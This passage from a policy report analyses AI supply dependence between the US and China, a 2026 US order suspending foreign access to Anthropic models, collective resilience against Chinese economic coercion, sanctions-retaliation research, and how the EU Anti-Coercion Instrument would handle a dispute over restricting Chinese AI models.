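Beijing could also withhold the AI models themselves. In mid-2026 China's commerce ministry led about a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered closed and open models, including some unreleased ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on three unnamed people. Two of them said any limits might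 apply only to future models.

The motive seems to have been security rather than pressure on any particular country. Officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, and they could expect Chinese models to catch up. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), thought China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

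The draft export rules that followed on 16 October are narrower than the talks suggested. They add 40 technologies to China's control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Besides setting the limit of 2 trillion parameters, they cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models ranked in the global top ten for capability, according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. They would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly obtained permission to release models openly and abroad. Public consultation ended on 15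 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

The draft exempts both technology that is already public and access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final rules keep these exemptions, a foreign company could still use the newest Chinese model online but might not be able to download it. In that case, it would have to send its data to the provider and rely on a service that Beijing could later order the provider to stop.

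In a cut-off, a company that uses a model hosted in China would lose access the same day. If its software depended on that particular model, the company would have to rewrite and retest the software before switching. A company that had downloaded the weights would notice nothing at first, and neither would customers of a European cloud provider running its own copy, but their models would gradually become outdated. The News International puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a country that received no new Chinese weights for a year would be running models about 19 months behind the best. That lag would be a serious problem for defence against hackers, though it would hardly affect simple tasks such as summarising letters.

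Such a cut-off would also harm China, because it would push foreign developers towards other suppliers and end the influence China has gained by releasing its models openly. Beijing is not known to have denied any country access to Chinese AI models over a political dispute. The United States, however, has already shown how suddenly a country can lose access to a hosted model.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

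On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in *Lawfare*, note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to the chips used to train one. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

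Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed what it took to be the evidence and found that other public models could do the same things. It complied but called the order a misunderstanding, a claim in which it had an obvious commercial interest. Still, an allied government could not have assessed the order for itself, because Washington published no criteria for it.

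The controls lasted 18 days, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. Access returned in stages, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos, and foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* that Washington had lifted the controls on both models, but a week later only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos, according to The Straits Times. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls whenever it sees fit.

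The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working, and most customers could fall back on them. But companies that had built the new models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that buying through a large cloud provider did not protect these companies, because the order bound the company that made the model. OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns.

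European officials objected without breaking with Washington. The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Yet by 1 July the Commission was looking forward to talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and relying on an OpenAI security model in the meantime. The EU and several of its members had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains.

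### How removing Chinese models can deepen dependence

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from one or the other, according to CNAS figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that excludes one mostly ends up buying from the other.

Suppose American models do 60% of a country's AI work, Chinese models 30% and European models 10%. If the country bans Chinese models and their users switch to American and European ones in the existing 6-to-1 ratio, the American share rises to 86%. The last part of that increase matters most, because a supplier's power grows fastest near a monopoly. Washington may also now expect something in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

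The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points to the opposite risk, that fear of an American cut-off may push countries towards Chinese AI. CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is too strong, since a government can forbid its own companies to use a model, even if it can't disable copies abroad.

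This suggests that dependence is determined more by whether a country runs a model itself or rents it than by the model's nationality. A bank that replaces Qwen on its own servers with a hosted American service gives Washington a new power to switch the model off, which it would not do by switching to an open-weight model from Nvidia. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's independence by the share of its computing power and of its frontier models that come from national sources. By the second measure, a middle power scores zero whether it rents Claude or runs Kimi on its own machines, although only Claude can be cut off overnight. A government would learn more by measuring what share of its important systems would still work a week after a foreign government ordered its access to models cut off.

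Even downloaded models leave a country partly dependent on the United States. Outside China they mostly run on American-designed chips, and the download site Hugging Face is run by an American company. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such limits could leave a country's American services and its Chinese fallback subject to the same jurisdiction. They advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them. A government that wants Chinese models out of daily use could still keep such copies in reserve, isolated from sensitive networks, at least until it has tested a replacement.

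### What national and European models can replace

No middle power can soon replace the best American models with its own. Training a single leading model is projected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and the cost keeps rising. The EU plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, while Colossus 2, a single American data centre, has about 550,000. National data centres often change the kind of dependence without ending it. According to CNAS figures, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

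A country that restricts Chinese models needs substitutes that can do what its firms were using Chinese models for, which is often cheap, routine work. The substitutes don't need to match the best American models. France's Mistral publishes the weights of capable general models. In 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can inspect it far more thoroughly than Qwen. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, the largest model from China's Moonshot. Models like Mistral's and Apertus can translate, classify documents and answer questions from an organisation's own files. They are much less likely to satisfy a software company whose agents work unsupervised for hours.

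Cyber defence is an intermediate case. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much of it, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't require the most capable models. For the harder work, they cite a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven. A defender that had to rely on open-weight models would therefore be well behind an attacker using the best closed model. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get weaker results from them than the testers did.

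A modest fallback is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight models for its government and critical infrastructure on its own machines for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They put the cost of adapting a model to a national language at less than $10 million. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the second assumes that someone else has already trained the base model.

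That base is often Chinese. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its competition to build a national AI model because Naver had used a component of Qwen to process images. South Korea has one of the strongest AI industries of any middle power, so other governments that order a national alternative should check what their supplier built it from.

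## Collective resilience and the threat of joint retaliation

A country that could not withstand Chinese pressure alone might be able to restrict Chinese AI if others promised to support it. Victor Cha, whose team assembled the largest collection of coercion cases, proposed the best-known plan for such a promise, which he calls collective resilience. States would jointly promise trade retaliation if China coerced any one of them. The plan is modeled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

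### The goods China needs

*Collective Resilience* (Cha 2023) argues that China depends on the countries it has coerced, even though most of them depend on it more. Many of them supply goods that China can get from few other foreign sources. A single country that withheld one such good would achieve little and invite more punishment. If many countries promised in advance to withhold such goods together, the expected losses might deter Beijing from acting at all. By contrast, finding new buyers or moving supply chains out of China protects only one product at a time, and Beijing can target another.

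In testimony to Congress in 2023, Cha counted 412 goods, worth $46.7 billion in 2022, for which the 18 coerced countries in the collection supplied more than 70% of China's imports. For 169 of these goods, worth $12.8 billion, the share was above 90%. Cha proposed that collective resilience start with the G7 and Australia, which are too large for China to coerce easily one at a time.

| Supplier | High-dependence goods | Value in 2022 | Average per good |
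|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 124 | $5.0 billion | $40 million |
| United States | 87 | $11.5 billion | $133 million |
| Germany | 64 | $0.8 billion | $13 million |
| Italy | 55 | $1.2 billion | $22 million |
| France | 27 | $2.5 billion | $92 million |
| Canada | 18 | $5.1 billion | $283 million |
| Australia | 14 | $10.6 billion | $754 million |
| United Kingdom | 6 | $0.5 billion | $80 million |

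The number of goods makes this leverage look broader than it is. Japan, Germany and Italy supply more than 60% of the goods in the table but less than a fifth of their value. China imported about $2.7 trillion of goods in 2022, so the 412 goods together made up less than 2% of its imports.

The total also includes goods of very different importance to China. Japan supplies over 90% of China's imported silver powder, which Chinese companies need to make solar panels. The United States supplies over 80% of its imported Kentucky bluegrass seed, which China uses for football pitches, and Britain and Japan supply nearly all its imported whisky. Beijing would worry far more about losing the silver powder than the whisky.

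Cha's measure also leaves out what China makes for itself. Suppose Chinese factories produced 80% of the silver powder that China uses, and Japan supplied 94% of the rest. Japan would look almost indispensable by this measure, but it would provide less than a fifth of the total.

The 2026 book by Cha, Ellen Kim and Andy Lim partly corrects this. It uses 2024 data, lists nearly 600 high-dependence goods, and identifies the second and third suppliers of the most promising ones. South Korea supplies about 94% of China's imported OLED displays, a common type of phone screen, and Japan and Taiwan supply nearly all the rest. Covering that remaining share too would add a lot to the coalition's power.

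The book divides China's exports of a good by its imports to judge whether China could replace the imports with its own production. If China exports twice as much as it imports, it could probably keep more at home. If the ratio is below one, a cut-off should hurt. In the recording of the launch released by State of Play, Cha said a better public measure was hard to find. But if Chinese factories make a good only for Chinese customers, China exports none of it, so the ratio would wrongly suggest that China couldn't replace its imports.

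The plan Cha described at the launch also requires less of each member, which would withhold only one or two goods. This makes joining easier but weakens the threat. If all eight countries in the table withheld two goods of average value, China would lose about $1.5 billion of imports a year, less than 0.1% of its total. The members would have to choose goods that matter much more to China than their dollar value suggests.

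### What a coalition changes in the decision rule

In the decision rule, China applies pressure when q × B > K + R. A coalition raises R, the expected cost of joint retaliation, which has two parts:

R = r × H

Here r is Beijing's estimate of the chance that the members will act, and H is the harm they would do. In the invented example, Beijing expected to gain $60 million from pressure that cost it $50 million, so it would hold back if the expected harm from retaliation, R = rH, exceeded $10 million. If the coalition could do $200 million of harm, the chance of action would have to exceed 5%. If Beijing also gained $40 million from frightening other countries, that chance would have to exceed 25%.

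A coalition can therefore deter Beijing even if its members seem unlikely to act, but only on issues of modest importance. If a concession were worth $3 billion to Beijing instead of $300 million, Beijing's expected gain would be $600 million, and even a coalition certain to act would not deter it. Taiwan is presumably that important to Beijing, but a government's choice of AI supplier probably is not.

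If the partners also promise compensation, they raise C, the help the target expects to receive. The promise is useful even if Beijing doubts that anyone will retaliate, because the target only has to believe that its partners will pay.

### Where the promise could break

Some members would profit from a partner's trouble. After China shut out Australian coal and barley in 2020, Canada sold it more of both, which lowered K, China's own cost of applying pressure. A pact could forbid members to fill the gap. This would raise K but lower d, the share of the loss that the target recovers, because Canadian barley sold to China leaves room for Australian barley in other markets.

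Retaliation would also be expensive for a few exporters. China makes most of the world's solar cells, so a Japanese producer of silver powder shut out of that market would have few other customers. Katada, in *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It* (2026), a paper for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, doubts that companies would go along, because their loyalty to a nation is weaker than an army's and those with global networks find ways around trade barriers. Cha admits that companies might refuse and that governments would need new laws. The proposed remedy is a compensation fund paid for by the larger members, and access to other markets. The fund would have to cover the exporters that carry out the retaliation as well as those China targets first.

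Beijing may not believe the threat. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner expected China to test any such coalition at least once, and distrusted an argument that relied so heavily on "political will". He pointed to a 2022 survey of South-East Asian elites in which 43% would side with China if they had to choose between it and the United States. According to an essay he cited, the Cold War coalition that restricted exports to communist countries was easier to build because its members all strongly opposed communism. Cha's 2023 testimony partly answers these objections by relying on the G7 and Australia rather than South-East Asia, and Drezner had already conceded that European members made the plan more plausible.

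China's pressure on Japan since November 2025 has informally tested collective resilience, with discouraging results. Cha wanted South Korea, Australia and the United States at least to criticise China publicly. He said at the launch in January 2026 that Washington had instead advised Prime Minister Takaichi to tone it down, and that Seoul had treated the dispute as a matter between Japan and China. None of the three countries had promised to do more. But if they stay quiet when China punishes a G7 member, a smaller country has little reason to expect them to retaliate on its behalf.

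The United States supplies almost a third of the value in the table, and it has begun to coerce its own allies. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that opposed his position on Greenland. Cha acknowledged this difficulty in a lecture at Indiana University that March, according to the university's *Event Recap* (2026). At the launch, he had hoped that American coercion would prove temporary, and suggested that Trump could gain leverage over China by organising the allies instead of putting tariffs on them. He may be right, but a government planning an AI restriction now would be relying on a change in American policy that has not happened.

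The members would also have to agree on when to act. Katada observes that China rarely announces its coercion, so members could argue for months about whether a customs delay counted as coercion. Most Asian economies are reluctant to name China as an enemy. Cha accepts that a full pact would need a way to settle such questions, but argues that even talking publicly about a pact would reduce the fear that Chinese pressure depends on.

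If the members did act, China could hit back harder. Katada warns of an "arms race" that could break up the world economy. Cha considers the coalition's threat purely conditional, since members would retaliate only if China coerced someone first. But China's countermeasures could include restrictions on rare earths, which are much harder to replace than most of the goods on the coalition's list. Melanie Hart, who led the American effort to help Lithuania, objected at the launch that most targets are small or medium-sized countries that want a dispute to end quickly. They expect China to hit them hardest if large countries join in, and they fear that investors will leave while the dispute lasts.

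In the invented example, the country's restriction was worth $100 million, and China's pressure would cost it $600 million after trade diversion. Without compensation, the restriction was worthwhile only if the chance of pressure was below about 17%. If joining a coalition raised the cost of any dispute by half, the chance would have to be below about 11%. A coalition that only slightly reduced the risk of pressure could therefore leave its weakest member worse off.

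The threat will also weaken over time. Cha's team found in trade data that China is already reducing its dependence on Western-aligned countries, above all on Japan. If the coalition withheld a good, Beijing would have a strong reason to pay for domestic production, as Japan paid for new sources of rare earths after 2010.

Katada prefers diversification and wider trade agreements, such as the CPTPP, a Pacific pact that Japan helped to rescue. Cha agrees that diversification is necessary but calls it defensive, since it does nothing to discourage the next attempt at coercion. Katada's remedy is a practical first step for a middle power, which can start to diversify without commitments from other countries, although the process takes years.

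### Does outside backing reduce retaliation?

No one has tried Cha's plan, so there is no direct evidence that it would deter China. *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, by the Oxford political scientist Claas Mertens, provides evidence on the narrower question of whether countries that impose sanctions suffer less retaliation when an international organisation backs them. Mertens used a dataset of 1,412 sanctions episodes that began between 1945 and 2005, and treated each sanctioning country in an episode as a separate case, which gave 2,007 cases. The target counted as retaliating if it adopted its own sanctions against that country within 365 days.

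The simplest version of the model that includes both power and backing is

chance of retaliation = Φ(−1.402 + 0.131W − 0.828S − 0.136WS)

W is the natural logarithm of the target's GDP divided by that of the sanctioning side. S is 1 if an international organisation supports the sanctions and 0 if none does. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. The risk rises with the target's size if the sanctions have no such support, but stays low at any size if they do, because the two terms that contain W almost cancel. Australia's economy is about a tenth the size of China's, so W is about 2.3 when China is the target. The formula gives a 14% risk without an organisation's support and about 1% with it.

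A weak country may drop a threatened sanction because it fears retaliation, so the sanctions that go ahead may carry an unusually low risk of it. Mertens's main model allows for this by first estimating which threats turn into sanctions. For a country with a little under a third of its target's GDP, the estimated risk of retaliation is 12.2% without backing and 1.7% with it.

Organisations may also prefer to back sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway. Mertens tested this possibility in a separate model, and also compared each pair of countries before and after the sanctions. Backing still helped weak countries in both tests, but in the fullest before-and-after comparison it had no clear effect when the two sides were about equally strong. The main result also rests on only 73 instances of retaliation. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government says that smaller states with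 such backing can sanction larger powers "without inviting retaliation", which is too confident given so few cases.

The finding carries over only partly to AI. Unlike sanctions, a ban on Qwen in hospitals is not meant to make another state change its policy. The data also end in 2005, before most of the cases of coercion that Cha collected. Liu and Mertens note in *The Target Strikes Back* that China and Russia have increasingly used sanctions themselves and that both passed laws for this purpose in 2021. China also often prefers unannounced retaliation, which is hard to capture in any dataset.

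Backing is also defined loosely here. An earlier draft, *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict* (Mertens 2022), counts an organisation as involved even if one member has only proposed that it act. The main analysis treats the EU as a state, so the EU's support for its own measures doesn't count. The UN Security Council could hardly back a restriction on Chinese technology, since China has a veto there. A technical or economic body such as the OECD is a more realistic source of support.

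The draft also describes a case that resembles an AI restriction more closely than most sanctions do. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. The rule treated all airlines alike, but 26 countries threatened to retaliate, and China suspended the purchase of 45 Airbus planes worth $14 billion. The EU retreated and later limited the charge to flights within Europe. No international organisation had supported the EU, and its opponents' combined economies were more than twice the size of its own. An AI restriction aimed at China would at least be less likely to unite so many countries in opposition.

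### What allies have done so far

The closest existing body to Cha's coalition is the G7's Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion. Leaders launched it at Hiroshima in May 2023 to improve their collective "deterrence and response", according to their statement, quoted by Agence Europe. Members would give early warning, share information quickly and consult regularly, according to *G7 leaders agree to new initiative to fight economic coercion*. The leaders said that countries trying to exploit economic dependence would fail and face consequences, but they did not commit any member to a particular response.

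The platform has produced no publicly known joint retaliation against China. It may have helped governments in private, but a deterrent has to be visible to the country it is meant to deter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Designing Resilience* notes that the 2025 G7 summit ended without a leaders' statement. ECFR's *Boosting economic security collaboration*, a February 2026 paper by think tanks that advise the G7, proposed adding a contact group to deter and respond to coercion by "non-G7 actors". That wording would exclude American tariffs on allies, and countries that face both kinds of pressure might find it one-sided.

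The language became firmer in 2026. On 6 May the G7's trade ministers said they "stand ready to take actions, where necessary", according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ready to Take Actions against Economic Coercion* (2026). The G7 Research Group records that the forms of coercion that worried them included "arbitrary export restrictions" on critical minerals. In June the leaders agreed in Evian to coordinate stockpiles of these minerals, with a larger role for the International Energy Agency, according to News Times' *G-7 sets up critical minerals alliance and crisis platform* (2026). Stockpiles reduce the harm China can do, so they raise d rather than R in the decision rule. Governments seem to find stockpiling easier to agree on than retaliation.

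Partners have done more to help individual victims. Besides the American export credit and farm purchases, Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. After China stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples in 2021, Japan raised its purchases from about 2,000 tonnes to about 18,000, but China had been buying more than 40,000. When China banned Japanese seafood in 2023, the US military began buying some for its bases. Its first order was for just under a tonne of scallops, while Japan had sold China over 100,000 tonnes the year before.

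Such help is most useful when it is quick and matches the loss. In 2020 Australia received sympathy, which Hart described as "diplomatic thoughts and prayers", but little relief for its barley, wine and lobster producers. Hart's team improvised the Lithuanian package with hardly any money of its own, and the effort depended on the Biden administration's leaders giving it priority. By January 2026, Hart said, nobody at the State Department was assigned to counter Chinese economic coercion. Hart wanted permanent staff and a modest budget, for example to supply Philippine farmers with seed if China blocked their bananas, or to rehearse with a government how to handle a dispute.

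This kind of aid avoids most of the problems of joint retaliation. One willing partner can provide it, no exporter has to give up sales, and China has less reason to escalate. Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argued at the launch that it need not be expensive, because Chinese pressure works more through fear than through damage.

### Would a restriction on AI models qualify?

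If the partners promised to retaliate whenever China punished one of them for an AI restriction, they would be committed to defending decisions they had not made. One government might exclude DeepSeek from its ministries, while another might ban every Chinese model from its market. If both could count on the same support, the second would have less reason to consider whether its ban was worth the risk of Chinese coercion. Partners would therefore want to agree beforehand on which restrictions they would defend.

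Allied governments might not agree on much, because many of their own companies use Chinese models and the threat from those models is harder to show than a missile or a closed port. A restriction on official devices would be easy to defend, but it has so far provoked little more than complaints and hardly needs a coalition. A market-wide ban is the most likely to bring serious retaliation and the hardest for other governments to justify to exporters who would lose sales by supporting it. A joint promise to retaliate would be most useful for rules between these extremes, such as excluding hosted Chinese services from power grids and hospitals.

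Washington wants its allies to avoid Chinese models, so it might support them against Chinese retaliation more readily over AI than over some other disputes. But American developers would gain many of the customers that Chinese developers lost. Beijing could then present the restriction as protection for American companies, and a Japanese or German exporter might wonder why it should lose business in China so that American developers can sell more. And since the White House would not risk putting DeepSeek on the US Entity List, allies cannot safely assume that it would take a greater risk for them.

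Several middle powers could instead adopt the same limited restriction on the same day. China would then have to punish all of them, which would raise its own costs, or single out one country for a restriction the others had also adopted. It could still choose the weakest, so the others would need to have credit and alternative buyers ready for that country. They could promise this support without first agreeing to withhold any goods from China.

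## The EU Anti-Coercion Instrument, step by step

The European Union can retaliate jointly against economic coercion under the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023). The EU adopted the law largely because of China's treatment of Lithuania, and it came into force on 27 December 2023. A member state whose exports China blocks cannot impose its own tariffs in return, because only the Union can make trade policy. The member state has to persuade the European Commission, and then most of the other 26 governments, to act for it.

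### What counts as coercion

Under Article 2, economic coercion exists when a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a "particular act". The measure must also interfere in a legitimate sovereign choice.

These terms are broad. A "measure" can be an omission, such as a customs office leaving paperwork unprocessed, and a credible threat of one is enough. A "particular act" can be a public agency's statement of its position, so the Czech cybersecurity agency's warning about DeepSeek would qualify.

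The Commission and the governments must consider how severe, widespread and lasting the measure is, whether the country has a pattern of such interference, and how far it intrudes on European sovereignty. They must also ask whether the country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as peace or human rights, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold. Its preamble says that only coercion with a "sufficiently serious impact" should fall under it. But *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, an explainer from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, argues that a licensing delay or a discriminatory inspection can qualify even if the commercial damage is limited, provided it is clearly linked to an attempt to force a policy change. The preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, but a government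 that wanted to avoid a dispute could cite it when the victim is small.

### An invented case

Suppose a small member state bars a Chinese AI model from its power grids and hospitals on 1 March 2027. China's foreign ministry tells it to correct its mistake. From 1 April, Chinese customs stops clearing the country's machinery and cheese, though Beijing publishes no order. China had been buying €400 million of these goods a year. The member state spends a month collecting evidence and, on 1 May, asks the Commission to examine the case.

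| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission | Normally up to 4 months | By 1 September 2027 |
| Determination that coercion exists | Council of the EU, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 | By 10 November 2027 |
| Talks, and a decision on whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months | By 10 May 2028 |
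| Adoption of countermeasures | Commission, after a committee of member states votes | No separate deadline | 10 May 2028 |
| Start of countermeasures | Commission sets the date | Normally within 3 months of adoption | By 10 August 2028 |
| Review | Commission, usually with another committee vote | For as long as the measures last | From August 2028 |

If every stage took the full time allowed, and the committee voted before the six months ended, the countermeasures would begin 15 months after the request and 16 months after the first shipments stopped. By then the exporters would have lost about €530 million in sales, or €320 million if they recovered 40% by selling elsewhere.

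None of these periods is a minimum, so the Council could vote within days. In urgent cases, the Commission can skip the final warning to the other country. But the German Marshall Fund points out that the deadlines are only indicative, so a reluctant government can use them to slow the procedure.

### Is the ban a protected choice?

China would probably begin by challenging the ban's legality. According to the instrument's preamble, coercion means demanding something that a country is "not obliged to perform under international law". If the ban broke the EU's World Trade Organization commitments to admit foreign computer services, Beijing could argue that it was only asking the EU to honour those commitments. Order 834, China's supply-chain regulation, allows countermeasures against "discriminatory prohibitions" on similar grounds.

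The hypothetical government has a reasonable answer. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and keeping power grids running is close to the core of that responsibility. The government can also cite the Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist intelligence work. WTO rules contain exceptions for security and privacy, although lawyers dispute how far those exceptions reach. China also blocked the cheese without first bringing a WTO case, which would count against China.

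A nationwide market ban on the model would be much harder to defend. The EU's AI Act sets common rules for AI products and limits the restrictions that individual states can add. The Commission would be unlikely to want to start a trade dispute with China over a national ban that might itself break EU law.

### How to prove informal pressure

Customs officers work for the state, so the Commission could easily attribute the delays to China. Attribution would be harder in a case like Ericsson's, in which the state-owned operator China Mobile gave the Swedish supplier a much smaller share of a contract. The Commission would have to show that China Mobile was following state instructions or acting under state control.

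Purpose is harder to prove than attribution. The Commission would have to infer it from the sequence of events and from trade data like those the OECD used. In the hypothetical case, the ministry issued a warning, the block followed within a month, and the same port kept clearing similar machinery from neighbouring countries. Beijing might cite a health problem to justify blocking the cheese, but that explanation could hardly apply to the machinery.

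Companies often hold the best evidence, such as a rejected customs form or a note of a phone call, but they fear punishment if they hand it over. The European Union's regulation therefore requires a secure channel for submissions and lets the Commission protect the identity of its sources. This should help with ordinary exporters, but it may not help a company that was the only one to receive a particular threat, since Chinese officials would know who had reported it.

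### Why the first vote is hard to win

If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the 27 governments meet, to confirm the finding. This takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Council can also decide to ask China to repair the damage.

The victims can't win this vote by themselves. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper by Lukas Schaupp of the Global Trade Policy Observatory, presents a dataset of 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. In the broadest episode, seven member states were directly targeted or particularly exposed, fewer than half of the 15 needed. Twelve of the 27 member states don't appear in the data. The victims also lack the population needed. The six member states that the United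 States threatened with tariffs over Greenland had only about 43% of the EU's population, even though they included Germany and France.

The dataset shows that a targeted country always needs the votes of governments that have lost little or nothing. It can't show how a vote would go, because governments also vote out of solidarity or fear that they will be next. It also omits coercion that companies and ministers did not disclose.

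Those governments have reason to hesitate. Suppose one of them thinks a yes vote creates a 20% chance that China will later target that country's exports, at a cost of €100 million. Its expected loss is €20 million. If it values deterring future coercion at only €10 million, it votes no, even though the finding imposes no tariffs. GTPO identifies this as the main flaw in the procedure, because governments start worrying about Chinese retaliation long before they have to decide on countermeasures of their own.

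China's methods make the problem worse. Wolf's *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (2026), a paper for the Centre for European Policy, cites research showing that China tends to begin with a few carefully chosen sectors and companies. Wolf adds that Europe's high-tech manufacturing jobs are concentrated in a few member states, so a shortage of Chinese inputs does the others little harm at first. The French Senate briefing *L’instrument anti-coercition, un bazooka commercial difficile à manier ?* (2026) raises the risk that close ties with Beijing could also lead some governments to block a finding. Even the targeted country may prefer a quiet settlement, particularly if a large exporter is close to getting its shipments released.

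### Talks and countermeasures

If the Council confirms the finding in November 2027, the Commission asks China to stop and offers talks. The two sides can negotiate, bring in a mediator or take the dispute to an international court or tribunal. China might release the machinery, keep holding the cheese and ask for more time. The Commission would then have to decide whether talks were still likely to end the coercion within what the regulation calls a "reasonable period".

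If talks fail, the Commission can respond when this is necessary to protect the EU's rights and serves the Union's interest, which includes the interests of European companies and consumers. It chooses from ten kinds of measure. Five affect goods: higher duties, limits on imports or exports, restrictions on goods in transit or inside the EU, and tighter market access under the rules on chemicals and on food and plant safety. The other five concern:

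- public procurement, where the EU can exclude Chinese suppliers, reject bids with more than 50% Chinese content, or mark Chinese bids down;
- trade in services;
- foreign direct investment;
- intellectual property rights;
- banking, insurance and access to capital markets.

Restrictions on services and investment can extend to Chinese-owned companies established in the EU if Beijing could otherwise evade them. The Commission can also target particular companies that the Chinese state controls, directs or gives privileges to.

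In the invented case, the Commission could restrict hosted Chinese AI services throughout the EU. That would turn one country's limited ban into a much wider European one and hurt European companies that rely on these services, but it would do little about downloaded models. Under the regulation, the response must not exceed the injury to the Union. Excluding Chinese suppliers from some public contracts would be easier to keep within that limit.

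The German Marshall Fund worries that this limit weakens deterrence against a government willing to accept economic losses for political gain. The limit may not matter much in a dispute over AI. In the decision rule's invented example, a 2% chance of retaliation equal to the target's $600 million loss would have deterred Beijing.

The delay is a greater weakness. If China released the goods in July 2028, a month before the countermeasures were due to start, the Commission would normally cancel them. China would have blocked the trade for 15 months without penalty. The EU can demand compensation and, in some circumstances, keep its measures in place until China pays. But many governments would probably be glad to end the dispute without the money.

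### The second vote and the review

Before the Commission can adopt countermeasures, it must put them to a committee of member states, which also decides by qualified majority. If there is no such majority for or against the measures, the Commission can't adopt them at that stage, but it can revise them or go to an appeal committee. Under the EU's general committee rules, the Commission may proceed if the appeal committee deadlocks too. It would be reluctant to do so, because under the regulation's preamble it should avoid going against the predominant view among governments. A deadlock in the earlier vote stops the case, but a deadlock over countermeasures might not, even though only the vote on countermeasures leads to measures that cost anyone money.

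Once the measures apply, the Commission must keep their effects under review. If China suspends its coercion, the EU must suspend its response for as long as the pause lasts. Restarting the response requires another committee vote. Beijing, which has extended its pause on rare-earth controls two months at a time, could exploit this rule by releasing shipments shortly before a decision and blocking them again later. The Commission ends the measures when the coercion has stopped and China has made any reparation the EU demanded, when the two sides reach a settlement, or when continuing the measures no longer serves the EU's interest. It then has six months to evaluate how well they worked.

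### Why the EU has not used it

The EU had several opportunities to use the instrument in 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund, it came close after President Trump's April tariffs, before the two sides reached a deal. The Sénat attributes the decision not to use it partly to Europe's dependence on American services and technology, which would have given Washington easy ways to retaliate.

China's rare-earth controls raised the question again that October. President Macron urged other leaders to consider the instrument, and Commission president von der Leyen said the EU was ready to use every tool it had. But the controls applied to buyers everywhere, and China's main dispute was with Washington, so the Commission would have struggled to name a European decision that Beijing wanted to change. European factories also needed Chinese licences immediately, and an open case might have made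 Chinese officials slower to grant them. China then suspended the wider controls, more likely because of its truce with the United States than because of any threat from Brussels.

The Nexperia dispute fitted the legal definition far better, because China was reacting to a specific decision by the Dutch government. But the government suspended that decision after seven weeks, less than half the time the Commission's examination alone could have taken.

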